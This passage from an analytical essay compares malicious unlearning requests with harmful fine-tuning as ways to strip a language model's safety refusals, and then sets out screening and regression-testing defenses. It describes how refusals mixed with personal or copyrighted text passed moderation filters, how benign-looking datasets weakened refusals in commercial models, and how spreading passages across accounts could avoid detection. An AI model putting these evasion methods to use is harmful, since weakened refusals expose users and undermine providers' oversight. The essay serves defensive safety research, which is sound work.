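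An unlearning service would hardly be cheaper for an attacker, because fine-tuning already costs very little. *Safety Risks Customizing Foundation Models Fine Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts the cost of a ten-example attack through OpenAI's service at $0.20. In the blog post *fine tuning azure ai foundry practical lessons* (2025), a developer reports paying about AU$100 to train on 10,000 examples through Microsoft's service. At that rate, 500 examples would cost AU$5. Customers also don't pay for a job that fails the safety checks, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

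A forget request would cost the attacker nothing, because the provider does the training. This would save the attacker only the few dollars that a fine-tuning service would charge. The provider could spend a substantial amount, including the cost of testing and releasing a new version of a large model.

The data for unlearning is slightly easier to get. Anyone can collect refusals by sending harmful requests to the target model, whereas harmful fine-tuning needs compliant answers from another source. Mushtaq and colleagues got such answers from older or weaker models, so this isn't a serious obstacle.

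Collecting the refusals is also risky for the attacker because it requires sending hundreds of harmful requests to a live service. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. OpenAI designed these checks to catch hazardous information, especially in biology and chemistry, so they might not detect every kind of harmful request.

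Fine-tuning gives the attacker much more control than unlearning does. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer chooses a base model, supplies the answers it should learn, and can immediately test the finished model and saved versions from the last three passes through the data. Someone who submits a forget request controls only the text. If the provider uses gradient ascent, the attacker may get a model that answers harmful requests with gibberish.

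Speed also matters because an attacker may need several attempts. If each attempt by either route had a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. A fine-tuning customer could make ten attempts in a few days, but ten forget requests would take most of a year if the provider took a month over each. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a run of rejected files might get an account closed, but fine-tuning would still allow faster retries.

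It is less clear which route is easier to trace. OpenAI's record of a fine-tuning job includes the organization and the training file, so an investigator who finds a dangerous fine-tuned model can look up both. A provider that combines many people's forget requests into one update may struggle to work out which requests caused the damage.

However, damage to a shared model is much easier to notice. Any user might report it, and the provider could restore the old weights. A private fine-tuned copy may go unnoticed, and OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models available until it retires the base model.

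An attacker satisfied with an open-weight model needs neither service. He can download the weights and fine-tune them on his own or rented hardware, or remove the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did, without any provider checking his data. Comparing the two services matters only if he needs a closed model that is better than the open ones, or wants to harm users of a particular service.

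### The GPT-4o test

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o on preference pairs, and Song and colleagues used this to imitate DPO and NPO unlearning of the model's refusals. They could only approximate NPO because customers couldn't change the loss function.

LLaMA-Guard flagged 7.7% of the original GPT-4o's replies on HEx-PHI, or about 23 out of 300. After the attack, the highest rates were 17.0% with DPO and 16.7% with NPO, or about 51 and 50 replies. The increase from 7.7% to 17.0% is unlikely to be chance, because its 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples. But 17.0% was the highest result from several forget sets, so the typical effect was presumably smaller.

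The researchers also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o with harmful data. OpenAI's data validation rejected all three harmful datasets, so there were no resulting models to test. Ordinary, harmless instructions passed the checks, but fine-tuning on them barely changed the harmfulness score.

One of the rejected datasets was meant to make a model more obedient without including openly harmful requests. In 2024, Stanford HAI reported that content moderation tools did not flag training examples of this type, and that 10 to 100 of them were enough to weaken a model's refusals. By the time Song and colleagues ran their experiment, the filters had changed and OpenAI was blocking the dataset.

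The effect on GPT-4o was far smaller than on the open models, where DPO and NPO had raised the HEx-PHI scores to between 61% and 77%. Song and colleagues say OpenAI checks the training data, the trained model and the model's replies while it is in use. Their attack got through the first two checks, so they think the third accounts for most of the gap. They also point out that OpenAI lets customers adjust only a few training settings, which would have made it harder to find the ones that work best on GPT-4o.

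The first explanation is less convincing than it looks, because a filter that blocks a fixed share of unsafe replies should block that share both before and after the attack. If a filter stopped three quarters of Llama's unsafe replies, Llama's score would fall from 7.3% to about 1.8% before unlearning and from 67.0% to about 16.8% after NPO. The score after NPO would then be close to GPT-4o's, but it would still be a ninefold increase, while GPT-4o's score only roughly doubled.

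Live safeguards could explain the smaller ratio if they caught clearly harmful replies more often than borderline ones. The original model's few unsafe replies may have been mostly borderline, while the attack may have added many clearly harmful ones that users never saw. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that the attack didn't weaken GPT-4o's refusals very much. The model's refusals were also repetitive, with only 56 different texts among 517 replies, so it may have unlearned those texts and refused in other words.

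The trained model may have passed OpenAI's check because the attack had only a small effect. If OpenAI blocks models above some level of harmfulness, it might have blocked a model whose score had risen to 60%. In that case the check partly worked, although OpenAI still released a model about twice as likely as before to give an unsafe reply.

Song and colleagues told OpenAI about the vulnerability and shared their methods and GPT-4o results. They don't report whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

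The researchers uploaded a file to a fine-tuning service and got back a private model, while other people's GPT-4o stayed the same. They showed that training against refusals could pass a filter that blocked training on harmful answers. An attacker with access to preference fine-tuning could have used that weakness without an unlearning service, so the experiment shouldn't be counted simply as a success for unlearning.

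### Does unlearning have an advantage in passing moderation?

An unlearning service arguably gives an attacker a special advantage because moderation filters screen for harmful material, and a refusal is about the safest text a model produces. Microsoft's data check, for example, screens for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. A file of polite refusals contains little in any of those categories, even though training a model against the refusals could be dangerous.

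But a fine-tuning dataset can also look harmless. Guo and colleagues used such datasets to weaken refusals in 13 open models and three commercial ones (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and two versions of Google's Gemini). They avoided harmful data partly because commercial services don't accept it.

The "refusal unlearning" technique is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with no forget set. "Unlearning" describes the intended result, not the method, so the experiment counts as fine-tuning in this comparison.

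Fine-tuning reduced the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's replies on HEx-PHI that the judge considered safe from 97.0% to 52.1%. Unsafe replies therefore rose by about 45 percentage points, nearly five times the increase that Song and colleagues achieved with GPT-4o. The two experiments used different target models, providers and versions of the judge, so the comparison doesn't prove that fine-tuning is the stronger attack, but the Gemini result does show that an attacker wouldn't have needed an unlearning service to get past a commercial provider's checks.

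Guo and colleagues' attack may cause a greater loss of ability. Some of the open models became much worse at writing database queries, although the Gemma models kept most of this skill, and the losses were greater on harder work such as mathematics. By comparison, the open models in Song and colleagues' experiments lost at most 2.4 points of average utility when they were made to unlearn their own refusals. This difference might matter to an attacker who wants a capable assistant, but it would matter less to one whose harmful questions are easy to answer.

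Other researchers take a similar view of moderation. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset may look completely harmless, and that the trained model may behave well in tests until it encounters a trigger only the attacker knows. Checking each file or finished model separately could miss both problems.

Filters can also be too strict. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that the service rejected training files they considered harmless. Outsiders can't easily verify these complaints, but a provider that makes its filter stricter to catch disguised attacks will probably also reject more files from honest customers.

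Unlearning therefore doesn't seem to be the only way to get past moderation. Both services are vulnerable when a provider checks the training data only for harmful words. An unlearning service might be easier to fool at first, since nobody has much experience running one. Or it might be harder, because the provider would expect personal details or copyrighted passages, and a file of plain refusals contains neither.

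### Which fine-tuning services remain?

Since Song and colleagues ran their test, OpenAI has begun closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped organizations that had never used fine-tuning from starting. On July 2, it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

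OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions from its standard service soon afterwards, on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for ending fine-tuning, so the decision isn't evidence that the company considers it too dangerous. But it means that someone who opens a new OpenAI account can no longer repeat the experiment.

Microsoft still sells fine-tuning through its Foundry platform. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, announced that existing customers could keep training those two models for longer. Microsoft also offers a form of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 and supervised fine-tuning for open models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tessl, a software company, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex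 AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This is Tessl's summary, not a statement from Google or Amazon, and it doesn't specify which models or methods each service allows.

The remaining services have more than one layer of protection. Microsoft checks the training data, then holds simulated conversations with the trained model to measure how often it gives harmful replies. Customers can't deploy the model if the rate is too high, and they can't change the thresholds. The conversations test only for the same four categories of harm as the data check, so a model that had become more willing to help with fraud or malware might still pass.

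OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. The customer log in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* shows OpenAI's system trying to run a test called "refusals_v3" on a newly trained model. The test failed three times because of internal errors. Its name suggests that OpenAI now checks specifically for lost refusals. If so, Song and colleagues' models might not pass today, but this single log doesn't show what the test contains or how strict it is.

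These changes make fine-tuning a closed model harder than it was in 2023, when ten harmful examples were enough, but they don't make unlearning easier to obtain. An attacker whom OpenAI turns away would more likely try another company or an open model than look for an unlearning service, which may not exist.

### A private copy or everyone's model

The two routes differ most in who receives the altered model. A fine-tuning service normally creates a separate version for the customer, while the provider's other users keep the original model. Microsoft states that it does not use customers' data to train shared models, and treats fine-tuning as a separate feature. An attacker can still do a lot of harm with a private copy, and a careless company could expose its own customers to one.

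In Song and colleagues' scenario, the provider applies the attacker's change to the model everyone uses, so even a modest loss of refusals could have a large total effect. Suppose users send the service a million harmful requests in a month, and the rate of unsafe replies rises from 7.7% to 17.0%, as it did in the GPT-4o test. The service would give 93,000 more unsafe replies that month. Real requests won't match a benchmark exactly, but a small increase in a shared model could still matter more than a large one in a private copy.

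A person who wants a model for his own use gains nothing from changing it for everyone. It may even hurt him, because thousands of other users could notice the problem and get the provider to reverse it. Changing the shared model mainly helps a saboteur, such as someone who wants to embarrass the provider or harm its users. The price of fine-tuning doesn't matter to him, because a fine-tuning service wouldn't let him change the shared model.

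Unlearning could plausibly take an attacker less money and effort than fine-tuning, even for private use. The attacker wouldn't have to pay for training or obtain harmful answers, and in the GPT-4o test the imitation of unlearning got through when openly harmful datasets didn't. If a provider built an unlearning service with weak checks while fine-tuning services kept closing or tightening theirs, the advantage could shift to unlearning. This might already be true of a company's internal model if its administrator accepts forget requests from employees but doesn't let them fine-tune.

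At present, there is a stronger case that an unlearning service is not a cheaper route for an attacker. Fine-tuning is available and costs little, so he would save little by switching. It also lets him specify the new behavior and keep trying until he gets it. Mushtaq and colleagues found that the two methods removed refusals to a similar extent on the same open models, so unlearning has no clear advantage in effectiveness to make up for the loss of control. Guo and colleagues' results also remove much of its supposed advantage in getting past moderation. An attacker who can use an open-weight model has less need for either service, because he can modify the model himself.

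No experiment has fairly compared unlearning and fine-tuning attacks on a commercial model. Song and colleagues tested an imitation of unlearning on GPT-4o, but OpenAI rejected their harmful fine-tuning data before training. We therefore can't tell from this test which method would have done more damage if both had passed the filters. Guo and colleagues successfully attacked other models through fine-tuning but didn't test an unlearning attack. Both results predate at least some of the restrictions now in place.

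A better test would need a provider's cooperation. It could put one commercial model through a working unlearning service and a current fine-tuning service, each with its normal checks, then count the attempts, costs and unsafe replies. It would have to repeat each run several times, because a difference of a few points between two single runs wouldn't show which route was more effective. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models because safety scores might not stay the same after trivial changes, such as a different random seed.

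## How can a provider screen forget requests before acting on them?

A provider can reject most requests to forget refusals without any machine learning, because almost nobody who submits a refusal has a right to have it forgotten. Refusals are harder to screen when they arrive alongside text that someone does have a right to remove, or in small numbers from many accounts. The sensible order is to check who is asking, whether they have a claim to the text, whether the model trained on it, what it contains, and what the combined effect of all the requests would be.

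### Who is asking, and what can they claim?

An identity check, like the one on OpenAI's privacy form, makes it harder to submit requests from hundreds of fake accounts and lets the provider trace the requester if an update goes wrong. It doesn't stop an attacker who uses their real name. It also does little inside a company that runs its own model, where the person submitting the request may be a trusted employee.

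The provider then needs to check that the requester has a claim to the text. In a privacy complaint, the passage should contain information about the requester or someone she can act for. In a copyright complaint, it should come from a work she owns. A file of plain refusals meets neither condition. This check also protects third parties. Li and colleagues, who built the system that works from a person's name, warn that people could submit other users' data and have the model forget it without permission.

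The provider has to check the requester's claim to each passage. Suppose a novelist submits 200 passages, 180 of them from her book. If the provider approves the whole file because she is a real novelist and most of the text is hers, the model will also unlearn the other 20 passages, whatever they contain.

An annotator or licensor with a genuine claim to safety data would pass both checks, and the provider would have to settle the claim with them before removing anything. These disputes take time, but the provider can block the disputed text from the model's replies while it decides, so personal details such as phone numbers don't have to stay exposed during a careful check.

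### Was the text in the training data?

A membership check tests whether the submitted text was part of the training data. In principle, it should stop an attacker who submits refusals the model has just generated.

*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can sharply reduce an image classifier's accuracy if the provider skips this check. The attacker took 10 to 100 training images, altered them in ways that people would hardly notice, and asked the provider to forget the altered versions. The provider then used gradient ascent to unlearn them. With full access to the model, the attacker could reduce its accuracy on new images to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, a ten-category test where random guessing would score 10%.

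Huang and colleagues then tried six ways of detecting the altered images. Each measured the distance between a submitted image and the stored training images, or between compact fingerprints of them, and rejected the submission if the distance was above a threshold. The threshold has to allow small differences because an honest person may submit an inexact copy, such as a photo that a phone has compressed again.

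Each method's AUROC is the probability that a random malicious image has a larger distance from the original than a random honest one. A useless check scores 0.5. Most of the methods scored above 0.7 when the attacker altered the images freely. When the attacker kept the alterations small, many scores fell well below 0.5, so the malicious images were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were. A provider that tightened the threshold to stop the attack would therefore block even more of the honest requests.

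These experiments attacked an image classifier's accuracy, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals. Part of the problem probably carries over to text, because honest requesters also submit altered passages, copied from a screenshot or typed from memory. But altered passages may be easier to spot than altered images, because an attacker can't change a word invisibly the way they can change a pixel.

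Refusals are short and repetitive, so a search of the training data for "I can't assist with that" would probably find it, either in the safety demonstrations or in chatbot conversations copied from the web. If the provider counts every match in favor of the request, it will approve the attack, so it should check where each match occurs. A match in the safety data is a reason to stop, even though a match in a novel would support a novelist's request.

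A company that runs an open model it didn't train has no training data to search. It could test whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to the text in a forget request, which can be a sign that the model was trained on it. But the model generated the refusals in an attacker's request, so it would assign them a high probability too, and the request would pass the test. This weakness matters because a company's private model is the most plausible target for the attack.

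A strict membership check also fails honest people who can't say which document their details came from.

Huang and colleagues suggest a better use for stored training data. The provider finds the stored image closest to the submitted one and unlearns the stored copy instead, so it never trains on anything an outsider has altered. The same approach should work well for text that mixes refusals with other material, though their tests used only images. For a passage that combines a refusal with a few lines from a novel, the closest stored text is probably the page of the novel, which contains no refusal. The provider would also have to exclude its safety data from the search, or the closest match to a plain refusal might be a real safety demonstration.

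Even when a provider uses stored copies, an attacker can still choose which genuine items to have forgotten. In tests with thousands of random forget sets, each containing ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the model usually misclassified about 3.8% of the retained images after unlearning, but a badly chosen set raised this to 30.9%. An outsider could hardly run thousands of trials on a provider's model to find such a set, but an annotator might not need those trials if she remembers which of her demonstrations covered the most dangerous subjects.

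*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that could get past both a membership check and a careful reading of the request. The attacker first spreads a weak malicious signal through the training data, then asks the provider to forget data that contain nothing malicious. Inspecting the forget set reveals little because the damage depends on data the attacker supplied earlier. The attacker must influence the training data well in advance, which is much harder than collecting refusals from a chatbot.

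### Why don't filters for personal or copyrighted text work?

A provider might agree to forget only personal information, falsehoods and copyrighted text, and use a classifier to recognize each. Song and colleagues built such a filter. In separate tests, the three classifiers had accuracies of 99.3% to 99.9%, but over 96% of the requests that mixed refusals with these kinds of text passed the filter. After Llama unlearned the requests that passed, using DPO or NPO, its harmfulness score on HEx-PHI was 53% to 61%, not far below the 61% to 67% it scored after unlearning plain refusals.

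The classifiers correctly flagged passages containing the kind of text they were built to detect. The mistake is in the rule, because finding a phone number in a passage is a reason to forget the number but not the rest of the passage.

The usual unlearning methods don't make that distinction. If a passage y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, its log-probability is

log p(y) = sum over t of log p(y_t | the tokens before y_t).

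Lowering this sum tends to make every token in the passage less likely. If a refusal takes up 15 of the passage's 60 tokens, it contributes a quarter of the terms, and unlearning makes it less likely along with the phone number.

A more capable classifier doesn't help if it applies the same rule. Song and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, two classifiers built on a small Llama model, and fixed text patterns for things like email addresses. Between 93% and 100% of the mixed passages passed.

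A provider could instead apply the forget term only to the words that justify the request. This would be simple for a phone number, and the refusal next to it would add nothing to the loss. It would be harder for a novel, because a whole page may qualify and the provider would have to compare it with the published text to notice an added sentence.

An attacker could target more than refusals. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that a malicious user can craft a forget request that makes a language model less useful to everyone else, partly because unlearning methods fail to separate harmless words from the content they should remove. A provider that judges requests by their topic could miss this attack too, as could a filter that checks only for refusals.

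### A classifier that looks for refusals

Song and colleagues propose adding a classifier that rejects any passage containing a refusal. They trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on 4,811 safe replies that the target model had given to harmful instructions, and on the same number of Wikipedia summaries as examples of acceptable text. They trained a second version on twice as much data, adding false news stories about COVID-19 mixed with refusals to the examples to reject, and stories without refusals to the acceptable examples.

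The table shows the recall for requests aimed at Llama, meaning the percentage of malicious passages that the classifier caught.

| Malicious passages | Original training | Broader training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed with personal details | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Mixed with more varied personal details | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Mixed with fake news | 71.5% | 84.7% |
| Mixed with copyrighted text | 70.1% | 89.2% |

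Song and colleagues report an average recall of 92.7%, the mean of the five figures after broader training. But an attacker wouldn't use the five kinds of passage equally often. If he knew or guessed which kind the classifier handled worst, the relevant recall would be 84.7%.

The classifier did well considering that the fake news, personal details and copyrighted text in the test came from sources it hadn't trained on. But Song and colleagues used the same procedure to mix refusals into both the training and test passages, so recall could be lower against someone who mixed them differently.

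Even a recall of 89.2% leaves a real risk. If an attacker submits 500 passages of the copyrighted kind, the number that get through is

500 × (1 − 0.892) = 54.

At 84.7%, it would be about 77. Both numbers exceed the 50 examples that still raised harmfulness scores about fivefold in the earlier experiments.

This calculation assumes that the provider discards the flagged passages and unlearns the rest. If the classifier flagged 446 of 500 passages in a single file, a sensible provider would instead reject the file and investigate the account. The figure of 54 therefore applies to an attacker who spreads the passages over many requests that the provider doesn't connect.

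It also assumes that the missed passages are as damaging as the average one. They may be less damaging, because a passage whose refusal is hard to detect may also contain less of it. The fivefold increase is an average, so it may not hold for a particular provider. An attacker could partly make up for this by submitting more passages. He would need to send about 4,600 to get all 500 past a classifier with 89.2% recall.

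The only test of a model after filtering used GPT-4o. The classifier caught all the plain refusals and 97.7% to 99.8% of the mixed passages. For plain refusals and those mixed with personal details, fewer than the ten passages OpenAI requires for a fine-tuning job remained. For the other two kinds, roughly a dozen got through, and the trained model's harmfulness score was 8.7%, compared with 7.7% for the original. The difference is about three replies out of 300 and could easily be chance.

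This result is encouraging, but the test was rather easy. GPT-4o's refusals are highly repetitive, which Song and colleagues think made them easier to detect, and even without the classifier the attack had raised the model's score to at most 17.0%. A similar test on Llama, with about 54 missed passages, would have shown much more clearly whether the defense works, but they don't report one.

### What would false alarms cost?

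Song and colleagues report only recall, which would be 100% for a classifier that flagged every passage. They don't give a false-positive rate, the percentage of legitimate passages that the classifier wrongly flags, so readers can't tell how many valid requests it would block.

The classifier learned to accept Wikipedia summaries and false news stories, which don't resemble the legitimate requests it is most likely to misclassify. For instance, someone might attach a chat in which an assistant revealed her address and then declined a follow-up question. A company might submit leaked emails that begin "I'm sorry, but we can't". A request to forget a novel might also contain refusals, since characters in novels fairly often refuse to help each other.

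To see what false alarms could cost, suppose the false-positive rate is 1% per passage. (This number is hypothetical.) Suppose also that a provider receives 10,000 valid requests in a year, each with 20 passages. The classifier would flag 2,000 of the 200,000 passages. The probability that a valid request contains at least one flagged passage is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18.

If the provider holds every request with a flagged passage, about 1,800 people with valid requests will wait for a review. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 300 hours. If the provider instead drops the flagged passages without telling them, those 1,800 people will get an incomplete result, and some will believe the model has forgotten information it can still repeat.

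A less drastic rule would hold a request only if the classifier flags at least three of its 20 passages. With the same 1% error rate, this would delay about ten of the 10,000 valid requests and still catch a single file full of refusals. The estimate assumes that errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if someone submitted a long chat transcript containing several refusals. That request would go to a reviewer, who could probably settle it quickly.

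A provider can measure the real rate of false flags by running the classifier on legitimate requests it has already received. But the more tolerant rule would let through an attacker who put only one or two refusals in each request, so the provider needs another check after it.

### What do the requests add up to?

Harm from small requests can build up, so a provider also needs a running count of suspected refusals across all accounts, in both granted and pending requests.

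The count can also help the provider estimate how many refusals the classifier has missed. If r is the recall, then

missed passages ≈ correctly flagged passages × (1 − r) / r.

If a screen with a recall of 0.892 flags 446 refusals, it has probably missed about 54 more. Suppose the 446 flagged passages came from 200 accounts that otherwise looked unrelated. The provider could infer that another 50 or so were probably among the passages it had approved, and hold the whole batch before unlearning anything. In practice, it would first have to subtract the expected false alarms from the flagged total, and it would have only a rough estimate of the recall.

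*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already compares each new request with everything the model has previously been asked to forget. It splits the new text into chunks and represents each chunk's meaning as a vector. If a chunk isn't very similar to anything in the history, the system unlearns it.

If a chunk is very similar, the system runs another test, because two passages can have nearly identical wording and still reveal different people's names. It calculates

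ΔL = |L_with − L_without|,

where L_with is the model's loss on the whole request and L_without is the loss after removing the chunk. A large difference suggests that the chunk contains something distinctive, so the system unlearns it. Otherwise it drops the chunk as redundant.

Their reason for removing repeated text applies well to refusals. When many requests share the same words, each round of unlearning makes those words less probable, until the model can hardly use them. In one of their tests, plain gradient ascent made Llama-3-8B rapidly lose accuracy on both forgotten and retained material within 25 requests. Their full system, which also changes the unlearning method and the layers it updates from request to request, handled up to 300. They mention a flood of malicious requests as a threat, but they designed the filter to keep the model useful and didn't test it on refusals.

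Removing duplicates might weaken an attack without stopping it. In Song and colleagues' experiment, deleting exact copies would leave 345 different refusals from Llama and 56 from GPT-4o, whose refusals were more repetitive. A similarity filter would remove more, though the loss test might restore some of them.

The same comparison could detect when many unrelated people submit nearly identical text, which a reviewer should then examine. Some of these clusters will be innocent, such as requests from hundreds of customers whose details appeared in one leaked list, but the reviewer can judge each cluster all at once.

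Keeping a history of past forget requests creates a privacy risk, because the history contains everything people most wanted removed. A provider could reduce this risk by permanently storing only the passages that look like refusals, which rarely contain personal information.

A patient attacker would still be hard to notice. In the hypothetical example, the classifier wrongly flags about 167 legitimate passages a month. If the attacker sent his 500 passages in one month, the number of flagged passages would jump to over 600. If he spread them over a year, it would rise to only about 204 a month, and the provider might attribute the increase to ordinary growth in requests.

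### Letting the provider build the forget set

A provider could avoid having to inspect text from outsiders by not accepting any. For example, Li and colleagues' system needs only a person's name, so an attacker can't insert a refusal into the forget set.

The system starts by asking the model about the person ten times and extracting the names, places and works in the replies. It scores each item v by

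s(v) = number of replies that mention v / number of replies.

In the tests on famous people, it kept items mentioned in at least two of ten replies (a score of 0.2 or higher). It then asked about each item in connection with the person to build a network of linked facts. Finally, it turned pairs of linked facts into short questions with the person's name as the answer. The unlearning method lowers only the probability of the answer, so a stray sentence in the question would not become a target.

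This takes far less work than a dispute over ownership. The system averaged about 88 rounds of questioning (up to 880 queries) for a famous person and about 14 rounds for an invented author from the TOFU benchmark.

The system can miss details, however. Li and colleagues compared the forget set for one TOFU author with the author's full profile. The set covered six of the eight entries, at least in part, but missed the author's gender and the parents' occupations. A real person might care most about a detail the system misses, and she could add it only by sending the provider more text.

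The system may also invent facts. When Li and colleagues varied the proportion of correct statements in the forget set from 0% to 100%, the results hardly changed. They think this suggests that the exact facts matter less than how well the set matches the model's own memory. It could also mean that the model mostly learns to avoid the person's name, which is the answer to every question, rather than forgetting what it knows about her.

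A provider would still need the earlier checks on identity and claims, because anyone can type somebody else's name. It should also limit requests to people and specific works. If the system accepted a subject such as explosives or "safety", it would question the model about the things the model refuses to discuss.

Even an honest request about a person could cause this problem. Li and colleagues tested famous people and invented authors, whom a model will discuss freely, but privacy complaints typically come from people who aren't famous. A well-trained chat model may decline to reveal their personal details, so a simple system that collected the model's replies would fill the forget set with refusals. Li and colleagues' system extracts facts and writes new questions, so it might produce very little instead. Providers that build their own forget sets should therefore run them through a refusal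 classifier too.

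## How can a provider detect and repair lost refusals after unlearning?

Some malicious unlearning requests will get past any screen, and even an honest request can weaken refusals it never mentioned. A provider therefore needs to check the updated model before releasing it. A safety regression test sends the same harmful prompts to the old and new models and compares how often each one refuses. The usual checks after unlearning don't include this comparison.

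### Why the usual checks report success

Song and colleagues showed that a model can lose most of its refusals and still pass the usual checks of forgetting and general ability, because neither check includes harmful requests. If the forget set contains refusals, the forgetting check is misleading, because the model scores better the more refusals it loses.

Mushtaq and colleagues tested each version of a model for general ability and accepted it if its score on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. When they made Qwen unlearn its safety refusals, the accepted version refused 13% of the cybersecurity prompts, down from 93%.

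They also measured how often the models refused prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. A provider that tracked only unnecessary refusals would have thought the damaged model had improved.

### What should a regression test cover?

Because of spillover, the test has to include subjects unrelated to the forget request. The seven subjects Mushtaq and colleagues tested are a reasonable start, but some of their test sets are narrower than their names suggest. The toxicity prompts are only about women, and the bias questions are only about religion. A model could do well on both and still have become more toxic or biased about race or disability.

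A provider can make a private copy of its model forget some refusals to see which subjects are most affected. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the pattern of damage across HEx-PHI's ten categories depended on the unlearning method but changed little with the forget set. A provider that always uses one method could therefore use the results from the private copy to decide which subjects need more prompts in its regular test.

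The test prompts shouldn't overlap with a retain set or with any data the provider uses for repairs. Otherwise the model might pass by learning those particular refusals. The provider should also switch off any separate filters during the test, since they could hide a change in the model itself.

### How many prompts does it take?

If a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts before unlearning and 90% after, the share it fails to refuse doubles from 5% to 10%.

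To judge whether a difference like this could be chance, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides it by its standard error, which gives a z-score. If each model gets its own random set of n prompts,

standard error = √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / n].

By convention, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant, because chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.037 and the expected z-score is 0.05 / 0.037, or about 1.35. A test of that size would miss the fall almost three times out of four.

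The provider should therefore decide beforehand how likely the test must be to detect a real fall. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this probability the power of the test and gives a formula for the number of questions. For a power of 80%, the expected z-score has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so

n = 2.80² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² = 432 prompts for each model.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces this number, because it removes the chance that one model gets an easier set. Let f be the share of prompts that only the old model refuses, and g the share that only the new model refuses. The formula then becomes

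n = 2.80² × [f + g − (f − g)²] / (f − g)².

If the new model loses 6% of the refusals and gains 1%, the refusal rate still falls by five points, but the test needs only 212 prompts.

That is the number for one subject, so seven subjects would need about 1,500 prompts. Testing each subject separately also raises the overall chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a harmless update has a 30% chance of failing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by seven, which raises the requirement to 337 prompts per subject, or roughly 2,400 in total.

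The provider needs many more prompts for subjects on which the old model refuses less consistently. The original Mistral refused 28% of the privacy prompts, and detecting a five-point fall from there would take nearly 1,200 separate prompts for each model. The provider could keep only prompts that the old model refuses, but it would then have to collect fresh replies from that model for the comparison. A model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse a borderline prompt once and answer it the next time, so a set chosen from one run's refusals would show a fall in refusals even if the model had not changed.

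A provider cannot make up for having too few prompts by sending each one ten times. Replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so ten of them carry less information than replies to ten different prompts. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, standard errors that account for this similarity can be more than three times those researchers typically report. Reducing an error three times as large to its original size would take nine times as many prompts.

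### When should an update fail?

A rule that rejects an update only if the fall in refusals is statistically significant favors careless providers, because a test with 20 prompts will hardly ever show a significant fall.

It is better for the provider to set the largest tolerable fall in the refusal rate in advance and approve the update only if the test can rule out a bigger one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such bounds to compare versions of a model. Suppose the limit is five percentage points, and the new model stops refusing 3% of the test prompts but starts refusing another 1%, a net fall of two points. If both models were tested on the same 300 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the fall reaches up to 4.3 points and the update passes. With 100 prompts, it reaches 5.9 points, so the provider has to test more prompts or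 reject the update.

A provider should apply the limit to each subject rather than to the average, because one subject can fall much further than the average does. When Mushtaq and colleagues made Mistral unlearn its cybersecurity refusals, its average score on the six other subjects fell by only about six points, but its refusal rate on safety fell by 30 points. A provider may also want a stricter limit for the most dangerous subjects, though halving the limit roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

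*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also includes a null test, which compares two sets of replies from the same model. Because the model is the same, any difference the test detects is an error from the judge or the statistics.

The judge's labels need extra checking when replies are garbled. Song and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi unlearn refusals mixed with copyrighted text, and LLaMA-Guard then flagged 67.7% of its replies on HEx-PHI as unsafe. The researchers read the flagged replies and found that 95.1% were broken. That leaves about ten coherent unsafe replies out of 300, fewer than the 15 from the original model. A provider relying on the classifier alone would have judged this mostly useless model extremely dangerous.

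A second classifier can catch some of these mistakes. A person should then read the replies on which the two classifiers disagree, and a random sample of the rest in case both make the same error.

Even ordinary errors by the judge make a fall in the refusal rate harder to detect. Suppose the judge correctly labels 98% of refusals but mislabels 10% of other replies as refusals. The measured refusal rates would be 93.6% and 89.2% instead of 95% and 90%, and the number of separate prompts needed for each model would rise from 432 to about 630. The provider can estimate these error rates by having people label a sample of replies. It should do this for both models, because unlearning can change how a model words its refusals.

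### Testing against the original model

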